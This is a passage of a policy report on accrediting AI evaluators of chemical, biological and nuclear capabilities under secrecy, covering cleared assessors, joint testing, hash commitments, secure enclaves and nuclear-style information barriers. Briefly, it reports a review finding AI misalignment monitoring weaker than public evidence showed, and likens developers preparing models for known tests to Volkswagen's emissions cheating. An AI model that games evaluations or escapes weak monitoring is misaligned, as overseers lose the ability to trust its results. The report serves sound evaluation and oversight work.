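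| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, how experts checked the marking criteria, graders' backgrounds, how often graders agreed | The marking criteria themselves; graders' names |
| Drawing out the model's ability | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, general techniques | Techniques for defeating safeguards |
| Model's performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Scores, if the government classifies them |
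| Comparison with people | 5 | Who took the test and how they did, or why a human comparison was not feasible | Results showing which steps experts find hard |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, time allowed for review, notable disagreements | Technical reasons for the disagreements |

The example question and answer is the only criterion that would nearly always have to be left out, but it is also the only one that lets an outside expert see and judge a question. A report could meet every other criterion that applied and still describe a test whose questions were far too easy. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test.

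One recommendation is to show details too sensitive to publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. A cleared assessor could fill this role. The statement should be specific enough to be wrong, unlike "The assessor found the questions appropriate." A better one would give the number of questions the assessor read, how many they thought relevant to a real obstacle, and how often they would have given a different mark from the graders.

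### When the missing details matter

A report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave a false impression because of what someone took out. METR found an example in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They looked at misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and not at CBRN weapons. (Anthropic's report treats chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains.)

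The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much, a mistake that would matter more as models became more capable.

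Sanitised CBRN reports could easily mislead in the same direction, because removing secrets will tend to make an evaluator look better than it is, even if everyone acts in good faith. The details too sensitive to publish will often be the weaknesses, which an attacker would most like to know. For example, assessors may be unable to describe an error in a nuclear answer key safely, but they can publish praise for the evaluator's record keeping.

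The reviewer's contract can reduce this problem. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, although it redacted nothing and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

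METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A short statement at the top said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

An accreditation body could require a cleared assessor to sign the same sentence after the classification officer has finished. The sentence reveals no secrets, and if the assessor refused to sign it, the Japanese government would at least know that something important was missing.

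### Would a foreign government believe it?

A competent cleared assessor is a good answer for a foreign government that thinks American officials may have been careless. The assessor helps much less if the foreign government thinks the United States wanted a particular result, because the assessor depends on the US government for access.

The suspicion can be reasonable, because a reassuring result would help American companies sell their models abroad and an alarming one could justify keeping a model from foreigners. The Commerce Department briefly kept two of Anthropic's models from foreigners in June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the opaque evaluations under Executive Order 14409 undermine trust both in the United States and abroad.

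Governments would probably differ on whether to accept another country's domestic check. Japan already depends on the United States for its defence and might accept a US check, much as NATO members accept one another's factory inspections. Brazil has less reason to accept one. China and Russia would almost certainly refuse US checks, and the United States would refuse theirs.

To improve its chances with the governments in the middle, the accreditation body could invite them to send their concerns before the visit and have the assessor answer each one with "yes", "no" or "cannot say". Foreign peer evaluators could also watch the same lead assessor assess an unclassified biology test. They would learn nothing about the nuclear questions, but they would see whether the assessor presses staff for evidence or accepts the first answer. A history of refusing or suspending evaluators would also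 help, since a body that had never failed anybody would be hard to trust on a test that no foreigner could see.

### Testing a model together

Governments can avoid some of this by testing models jointly. Each can then rely on its own staff's work as well as its partner's.

Britain and the United States have done the most visible joint testing. In April 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, now called CAISI. That November and December, the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

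The two reports covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, and the Claude report also covered safeguards. Neither had a chemical or nuclear section. The published biology results came largely from a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, which is very different from a secret weapons test. The institutes also ran separate, complementary tests, which let them compare findings, but the reports do not describe either institute assessing the quality of the other's questions, as an accreditation assessor would.

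Some CBRN-related work was therefore shared, but there is no public evidence that the institutes exchanged classified questions. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them. The institute regards the ability to use national security information as a particular advantage of state evaluators, but using it also makes their tests hard to share. At the time, the institute listed chemical, biological and cyber threats as the focus of its work on misuse, but not nuclear weapons.

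The institute also thought the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system was safe. Accreditation would only confirm that an evaluator can measure what it says it measures. But if methods keep changing, an assessor has few settled rules to apply, while two governments that test together can adjust their methods as they go. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, though evaluators still have no agreed method for CBRN tests.

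Joint testing takes more effort than accreditation because each partner needs staff available for every model. The AI Security Institute planned for one to two weeks to run and report on automated tests, and several weeks for the most intensive work with experts and human participants. An accreditation lasts for years and covers many tests. It is also meant to be useful to countries that took no part in it, while a joint test mainly benefits the governments that ran it.

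A third country should find a joint result from two governments more convincing than one government's statement. Two teams using their own questions are less likely to make the same mistake, and neither government can easily slant the result without the other noticing. The argument is weaker if the partners share intelligence, training and political aims, as Britain and the United States often do.

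These two are also the most plausible partners for nuclear weapon design, because their 1958 agreement allows some exchange of weapon data and now mentions nuclear threat reduction. They could examine each other's questions, run both sets on the same model and publish a joint finding. Japan would have assurances from two nuclear weapon states instead of one, but it would still see only what both had agreed to release.

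## Checking an evaluator's competence without seeing the test

When a security-cleared domestic assessor checks an evaluator, or two governments run a joint test, everyone else still has to trust what they report. Five methods could give a foreign assessor some direct evidence without revealing the secret questions: harmless stand-in tasks, sealed proficiency rounds, cryptographic commitments, secure enclaves and information barriers. Only some have been tried on AI models, mostly on a small scale.

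### Stand-in tasks

A foreign assessor can watch an evaluator run a harmless proxy task, but someone with access to the secret test has to check that the proxy is related to it. First, people who know the secret test write an unclassified proxy, and a classification officer approves its release. The evaluator then runs both tests on the same models, while the assessor watches only the proxy. Finally, the evaluator reports how closely the two sets of scores match.

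The assessor learns whether the staff can run, record and grade a test. Matching scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything. A history exam might rank ten models in nearly the same order as a test of weapon design.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic found a way for the company to use restricted expertise. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous answers from Claude models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read.

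Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. It needed examples to test the classifier, but it had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. Anthropic therefore used some sample prompts from the NNSA to generate many more, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

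In this preliminary test, Anthropic found that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. Real conversations were harder to classify. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of nuclear weapons, and Anthropic recognised them as harmless only after a second tool had summarised flagged conversations in groups. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

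A government can evidently extract something useful from secret knowledge and share it with people who lack full access. But this exercise tested only a safeguard, measuring how well the classifier recognises a dangerous conversation. The figures would have been the same whether or not Claude could design a weapon. The NNSA also supplied the indicators and sample prompts and then checked the labels, so if its experts had overlooked a route to a weapon, the exercise would probably have missed it too.

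### Sealed proficiency rounds

An organiser could test AI evaluators much as the OPCW tests chemical laboratories:

1. It collects answers written by AI models, some dangerous and some harmless.
2. Independent experts agree on the right grade for each answer, and the organiser seals the grades.
3. Each evaluator grades the same answers by a deadline.
4. The organiser opens the sealed grades and counts each evaluator's errors.

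Whether a low count means much depends on how many answers there were.

Suppose an evaluator grades *n* answers without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The bound is about 9.5% for 30 answers and about 1.0% for 300. An evaluator that gets nearly one grade in ten wrong would therefore still have a 5% chance of a perfect score on 30 answers.

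At ten minutes an answer, a round of 300 would take one expert 50 hours. It may also provide less information than its size suggests. If all 300 answers describe the same procedure, an expert who understands that procedure will get them all right and may know little about anything else. If only 30 of the 300 are dangerous, a perfect score limits the rate at which the evaluator mistakes dangerous answers for harmless ones to 9.5%, not 1.0%. The organiser should therefore report missed dangerous answers and false alarms separately.

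The same arithmetic makes the results for the nuclear classifier less impressive. Anthropic's three percentages are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would have contained about 80 harmless ones. With no false flags among 80, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as 3.7%. That bound applies only to conversations like the artificial ones, and the discussions of Middle East news were apparently different.

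A sealed round tests how well an evaluator grades, but not the quality of the questions it writes. The agreed grades may also be wrong. For nuclear weapon design, secrecy would limit the round to evaluators in one country, or perhaps in Britain and the United States.

### When two states test the same models

States that cannot exchange test questions could still compare their conclusions. For example, two states could each run their own secret test on the same ten models.

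| | State B flags the model | State B passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **State A flags the model** | 1 | 1 |
| **State A passes it** | 0 | 8 |

The states agree on nine models out of ten, or 90%. But most models passed both tests, and two careless evaluators who passed nearly everything would also often agree. The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for this. State A flagged 20% of the models and state B flagged 10%, so by chance they would agree on (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 74% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

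With only ten models, a kappa of 0.62 is weak evidence of agreement, although people often describe that value as fairly good. Changing one of state B's verdicts would have made kappa 1 if B had also flagged the disputed model, or 0 if B had passed the model that both states flagged. The plain agreement rate is not much more precise, since nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

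Waiting for more models would take years, and many new models are close relatives of old ones. The states would learn more by comparing grades on hundreds of individual answers, if they could share the answers and used similar procedures. Britain's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, has taken part in testing exercises with other countries and notes that small changes in method can greatly alter the results. A disagreement might therefore come from how each state prompted the model rather than from how much the state knows about weapons.

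### Committing to a test in advance

A foreign assessor may also worry that an evaluator changed its test after seeing the results. Cryptography can rule this out fairly easily. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash.

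Before testing a model, the evaluator adds a long random number to the file of questions and marking criteria, hashes the file and gives the hash to the accreditation body. After the test, a cleared assessor opens the file and hashes it again. If the hashes match, the file has not changed. A foreign assessor can compare the hashes without reading any questions, but has to trust that the cleared assessor hashed the real file.

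This method could also make sanitised files more trustworthy. The evaluator could hash each part of a past test file separately, including the date, the model version, the question, the answer and the score. The foreign assessor would then choose some files at random, and the evaluator would reveal only their harmless parts. The assessor could confirm that these parts were original. Each part would need to be hashed with its own random number, because otherwise anyone could uncover a hidden score from 0 to 4 by hashing all five possibilities and looking for the match.

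A hash commitment to a test file does not prove that the evaluator used the file or that its questions are useful. An evaluator could also commit to several versions and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result, so the accreditation body should accept only one commitment for each test.

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes using hashes to publish a dangerous test without publishing its answers. Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too. The auditor keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and on which their hashes agree, then publishes them with the hashed answers. A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches.

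This method lets an auditor see that the experts agree without learning what they agree on, so an accreditation body could use it to check an answer key that its own staff are not allowed to read.

The weakness of hashing answers is that attackers can guess short ones. If the answer is yes or no, an attacker hashes both words and sees which one matches. Bricman therefore recommends obscure answers and a deliberately slow hash function, with settings that limit one core of an ordinary computer to about one guess a minute. An attacker with a list of 10,000 chemical names would then need about a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100 cores. A language model makes guessing easier by putting the most likely names first. Including the question in the hash input at least prevents attackers from reusing one list of hashes for all the questions.

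The answers also have to be exact, because two good explanations in different words have unrelated hashes. This excludes the long written answers that experts grade in many CBRN tests. The questions are public. Publishing them could draw attention to dangerous subjects, and classified questions couldn't be published at all. Bricman considers hiding the sensitive questions among less important ones, but this makes the score less informative. If a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% and get all of those wrong.

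Hashmarks also do not stop a developer from lying about the score. Bricman accepts that they are useful only to developers who want to know how capable their own models are.

### Why both sides want privacy

An outside evaluator can avoid relying on the developer's word by running the test itself, but the developer may then learn the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluations need to protect both parties' privacy, and that earlier work mostly considered the developer's.

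They define the mutual privacy problem with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> be what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem arises when *P*<sub>M</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>M</sub>. For example, the evaluator may need to examine the model's weights, which the owner wants to protect. The owner may want proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, which could mean seeing the evaluator's secret questions.

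Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's own servers. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator may have no way to check that they stay out of training data. A developer that knows how the evaluator measures success can also prepare for that test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel. Because outside testing was voluntary, a developer that disliked an evaluator's conditions could also refuse to take part.

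There are reasonable objections to keeping the test from the developer. After one outside audit, Anthropic staff said they could have helped find more problems if they had known more about the auditors' method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can instead give evaluators more access and information, and that independence may be worth some lost efficiency.

Another objection is that nobody can scrutinise a secret evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators that meet a quality threshold. This works when the accreditation body can see the test, but if the test is secret from that body too, accreditation faces the same objection it was meant to answer.

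### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave lets two parties use their secrets in the same computation without showing them to each other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for AI evaluations. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages that others can recognise as coming from a genuine chip. While the enclave is running, the hardware encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the owner of the computer cannot read it.

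The two parties then go through these steps:

1. One of them starts the enclave, and the chip produces a signed hash of the software running on it.
2. Each party compares that hash with the hash of the software it expected. This check is called attestation.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the code that will run, and the enclave runs it only if both approve.
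5. The enclave releases the agreed result and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, a small public model, instead of an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset instead of secret questions. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, who ran the trial, puts the time much lower, at 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the computation with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

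The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. But neither risked a real secret. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code.

A larger trial followed in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google product, without Google seeing their prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a collection held by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered several kinds of harm, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate private set about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first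 double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

The trial was real progress from five public rows and GPT-2, but it left some gaps. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting the model to use only public software would have taken too much work. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. An enclave's guarantees normally hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break them. In this trial, however, Google owned the model, provided the cloud and helped verify the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design ideally requires.

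The trial used one graphics chip. The largest models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. The extra computation is under 5%, and Trask and colleagues regard legal agreements and code review as the main delay.

A foreign assessor could usefully combine an enclave with a commitment. For example, the evaluator could commit to a file of questions in January by recording its hash. In March, the enclave's signed record would show that approved code ran a file with the same hash on a particular version of the model and produced a particular score. Without seeing the questions or the model, the assessor would know that the evaluator could not have swapped the questions and that the developer could not have swapped the model.

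The record doesn't show whether the questions were good. It also covers less of the work when people do the grading, as AVERI's staff did after decrypting the responses. For a classified test, the enclave would probably be in a government facility, because a government would be unlikely to put nuclear weapon data in a commercial cloud. The trial's chips came from Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies, so a government that distrusts American officials might not trust the chips' signatures either.

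### Information barriers

Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem. If a state promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors want to know that the object in the container is a warhead. The state cannot let them look inside, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help states without nuclear weapons learn how to make such weapons. An information barrier measures the object, keeps the data hidden and shows only an agreed answer.

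Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a detector that records gamma rays from a sealed container and an electronic unit that compares them with the declared material. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the data.

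The host mainly fears a leak, because a hidden memory chip or an overly detailed display could reveal a weapon secret. The inspector is more worried that the host has rigged the device to show green whatever is in the container. Both fears are reasonable, and measures against one risk can increase the other. To prevent leaks, the host wants to keep the device on its own premises and stop inspectors from examining it after it has handled secret data, which would also make tampering easier.

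The two countries tried to satisfy both sides by designing the device jointly from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any part and can take the removed one to examine. After the measurement, the inspector can still check everything except the part that processed the data.

Norway and Britain tested two prototypes of the device in a 2009 exercise in which Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt, so nobody risked revealing a real design. By 2015 the device could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory by checking whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above an agreed threshold.

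The device still wasn't ready for real inspections. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) calls it a research tool. In a 2010 exercise the paper describes, the host would not explain how the container was built or give enough information about the building, and the inspectors could not rule out a faked measurement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence between the two sides was also easily disrupted in an exercise Britain and the United States held in 2010 and 2011.

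In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston try to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. They use a zero-knowledge protocol, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and they explain the idea with an example involving marbles.

Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number, because if Alice had rigged one pair, there was only a one in ten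 chance that Bob would leave her that pair. Bob cannot work out the number in the bags because he does not know how many marbles were in the buckets to begin with.

For warheads, a reference warhead and the one under inspection replace the bags, and neutrons replace the marbles. The neutrons pass through each warhead into a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host loads both sets with the same random starting values. If a detector counts from 0 to 7 and then starts again at 0, a starting value of 5 and a reading of 4 give a final value of 1. Each set of final values looks random, so the inspector can study it freely. Subtracting one set from the other cancels the random values and exposes any difference between the warheads. In computer simulations, this method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

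In a later version, the inspector randomly chooses which preloaded detectors go with which warhead. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, because a cheating host would have to guess the inspector's choice correctly every time. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) develops the method with further calculations, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment that confirmed two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

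An information barrier could compare an AI evaluator's secret grades with a secret answer key and show a green light if at least 95% matched. The American evaluator would fear that repeated use might reveal the key, since someone could change one grade, run the comparison again and see whether the light changed. The device should therefore allow very few attempts. The Japanese assessor would fear that the light was always green. Designing the device jointly and swapping parts at random would help, and a secure enclave could be a good way to build it.

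### Do the questions measure real danger?

The warhead methods also have a gap that matters even more for AI tests. Glaser and colleagues' method can show that an object matches a reference warhead, but somebody must first establish that the reference is genuine, because two identical fakes supplied by the host would also match. The British and Norwegian researchers discussed this difficulty with other governments in 2011 as the "initialization problem".

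Inspectors with the right equipment can recognise plutonium, but no measurement can show whether a question about weapon design concerns a real obstacle to building a weapon.

Suppose an American evaluator's 300 nuclear questions cover only obscure details that a bomb maker would not need. Its staff perform well on a stand-in task, and its graders make no errors in a sealed round. The hash shows that nobody changed the questions, an enclave shows that they ran on the right model, and a jointly built barrier indicates a pass. The model gets most of the questions wrong, so the evaluator reports that it is safe. But the questions left out every step that matters, and the model could help with all of them.

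*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says auditors should protect "construct validity", meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. None of the five methods can establish this for a secret test, so someone who understands the weapons still has to read the questions.

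## What a recognition arrangement could cover

Foreigners may not read the questions in some tests, so a recognition arrangement for AI evaluators needs a rule for tests that most of its members' assessors are not allowed to see. Governments could leave those tests out, recognise only the parts foreigners can check, limit full recognition to states that share secrets with each other, accept one another's assurances, or set up an international body with its own cleared staff.

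### Who wants recognition

The clearest demand for independent evaluation comes from Europe. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if the model has already been proven comparably safe or if they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

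The second exemption gives recognition some practical value. If only a few evaluators qualify, a developer can more easily claim that it could not find one. That claim would be harder to make if the EU also accepted evaluators accredited in Japan or the United States. The European Commission has been consulting experts on independence and qualification requirements for these evaluators, and accreditation would be one way for an evaluator to show that it meets them.

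The code also requires developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At the first, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but get little other information. At the second, they also see some of the model's internal workings and substantial documentation. The third gives them full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

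These levels describe what a developer shows an evaluator, whereas accreditation depends on what the evaluator shows an assessor, and both affect how far anyone can trust a result. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and even a very competent evaluator can miss a dangerous ability in that time. A foreign regulator would therefore need to know the evaluator's accreditation and how much access and time it had for each test.

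The international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the EU, has started to supply common methods. Its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for independent evaluators. An assessor could easily check whether an evaluator follows parts of it without reading any test questions. For example, the guidance says evaluators should not use the same questions to improve their prompts and to produce the final score, which an assessor could check from question numbers alone. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to improve prompts and 20–30% to produce the score.

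But the guidance leaves out expert assessment, studies of whether a model helps people, attempts to defeat safeguards, and most tests of AI agents. Much of the best evidence about weapons comes from expert assessment and studies of whether a model helps people. Guidance on these two methods may not come soon, because the members plan to give particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

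### Leaving sensitive tests out

The simplest arrangement would cover tests of things like biased or false content and exclude CBRN tests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest something close to this for rivals such as the United States and China. They warn that working together on CBRN evaluations could leak national security information. Besides the risk of revealing the test questions, techniques for drawing out a model's full ability can also make a rival's models more capable, and a good test of a dangerous ability would help someone trying to build a model that has it.

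Bucknall and colleagues expect cooperation on shared protocols to be easier than cooperation on evaluations, which they do not rule out, because protocols mostly record what both sides already know. On this view, rivals could agree on what an accreditation certificate should contain long before they agreed to look at each other's tests.

*Looking Ahead*, a University of Oxford policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), gives similar advice on how Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office should work together. It recommends that each develop and run its own evaluations when these need highly sensitive information or access to models, because every additional person who knows a secret makes it harder to protect. It also recommends that they keep sensitive risk estimates separate if these rely on companies' proprietary data.

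Yet Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that the two bodies recognise each other's evaluation results, and they think Britain's progress on CBRN evaluations could help the AI Office and developers who must comply with EU law. These recommendations are hard to combine because the British results most useful to the EU may come from the evaluations that Britain should keep to itself.

There is a good case for excluding secret chemical, biological and nuclear tests from a recognition arrangement. Exclusion breaks no secrecy law, needs no export licences, treaties or security-cleared assessors, and allows states that distrust each other to join. Common Criteria members can already refuse a certificate for classified uses and still recognise it, up to agreed limits, for ordinary ones. Exclusion is also honest, because accreditation bodies would not have to claim expertise in nuclear tests that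 they lack.

The main objection is that people will read the certificate as covering more than it does. Suppose a developer announces that an internationally accredited evaluator tested its new model for dangerous capabilities and found no serious problems. The announcement could be true even if the accreditation covered only tests for biased content, but a minister in Brasília might reasonably assume that assessors had examined the weapons tests too. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", in which an audit is right about what it examined but people draw the wrong conclusion about the whole.

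Ordinary laboratories also have limited scopes, but buyers rarely misunderstand them as badly. Buyers are unlikely to think that a test for lead in a mug's glaze also shows that the mug is dishwasher-safe. "AI safety evaluation" sounds much more comprehensive, so buyers may assume that an evaluator's scope is broader than it is.

Excluding the secret tests also leaves other governments no better informed about the gravest risks. Brazil, for example, would still have to decide on its own whether to believe an American nuclear result. And once governments had agreed on how to recognize the easier tests, they might feel less pressure to work on the secret ones.

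A certificate marked "nuclear weapons: not assessed" in large type would answer most of the first objection but none of the second. Leaving the second unanswered is probably acceptable for classified nuclear tests, where the arrangement has little to offer, but it is much harder to justify for biology.

### Is subject matter the right dividing line?

Some biology tests use only published papers, which assessors from almost any country could read. An arrangement that excluded all CBRN tests would therefore leave out the dangerous-capability tests that are easiest to accredit. It would also cover some non-CBRN tests that nobody abroad can check, such as the American benchmarks for hacking ability, which became classified in 2026.

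Two tests of the same subject by the same people can also differ in secrecy. SecureBio won a contract to develop biological evaluations for the US government's CAISI and later another for the European Commission (SecureBio, 2026). The European contract is part of a programme in which contractors develop evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", according to the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. SecureBio could therefore have a public biology test, a private European one and an American one with its own restrictions, and a rule based on subject would treat all three the same.

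The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already divides information more finely than this. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts material from biological tests into what developers should publish, what they should show only to trusted experts, and what they should keep private.

A better rule would be to cover a test if a qualified assessor, whom the other members accept, has been able to read the questions, the answers and the graders' reasons. This would include open biology tests but exclude classified hacking tests.

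Under an access rule, whether a test can be recognised depends on the assessor, since a Japanese chemist may be able to read a protocol that a Brazilian chemist cannot. Eligibility can also change suddenly if a government classifies a test or restricts a model. A government might classify a weak test to avoid foreign criticism, though the test would then lose recognition. The public register should therefore record who last read each test in full, and when.

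### Recognising what assessors have witnessed

Under the second design, all members would recognise an evaluator's general competence, but they would recognise its competence in a subject only if an acceptable assessor had witnessed it. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for auditors of AI companies, with tiered certifications and endorsements for specialities. An evaluator might have a general certificate and a biology endorsement but no nuclear endorsement.

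Accreditation is always for particular tests, so an accreditation body could accredit only the tests that assessors had examined in full. It could publish its general findings about the other tests in an annex, without the accreditation mark.

Evaluators could give foreign assessors a lot of information for that annex. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute accepts that evaluators cannot safely publish CBRN question sets, but wants them to explain how they created and validated the questions, perhaps with some artificial examples. It also recommends reporting the uncertainty in almost every score. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might have a true rate from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 does not show that another model is better.

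A receiving state would learn which tests it can fully trust and, for the rest, that the evaluator keeps good records and handles statistics properly. This seems the most useful design for a country outside the main alliances.

Its weakness is that competence in one subject may not carry over to another. Readers may also give the annex too much weight, and an evaluator that wants customers has little reason to correct them.

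### Full recognition among states that share secrets

States that already exchange secrets could go further and let one another's assessors see almost everything. A small group of European governments did this under SOG-IS for the higher levels of IT security testing.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, gives a rough idea of what such a group might share and withhold. Thurnherr proposes that the two institutes share evaluation standards with the whole international network by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed evaluation methods, because a leak could help attackers draw out the same abilities. They would withhold results from the network until a model's release, but might share them earlier with particular allies.

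Britain and the United States already do something like this. CEPA, a think tank, reports that when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to assess its safety. One of the institute's founders says the partnership is strong because of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the institute's published warning about Mythos concerned hacking, so the episode does not show that the two governments share CBRN questions.

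Members of such a group would learn nearly as much as the evaluator's own government. But the group would have to shrink for the most sensitive tests. Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no nuclear weapons, so American law would bar their assessors from seeing weapon designs, and only Britain would be left.

Outsiders would get a statement with more signatures, which is useful if each member did its own work. But Thurnherr warns that sharing too much can produce a research "monoculture", in which everyone uses the same methods and makes the same mistakes. If five governments all approved the same flawed set of questions, their statement would look more convincing than one government's but would be no more likely to be right.

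### Government declarations

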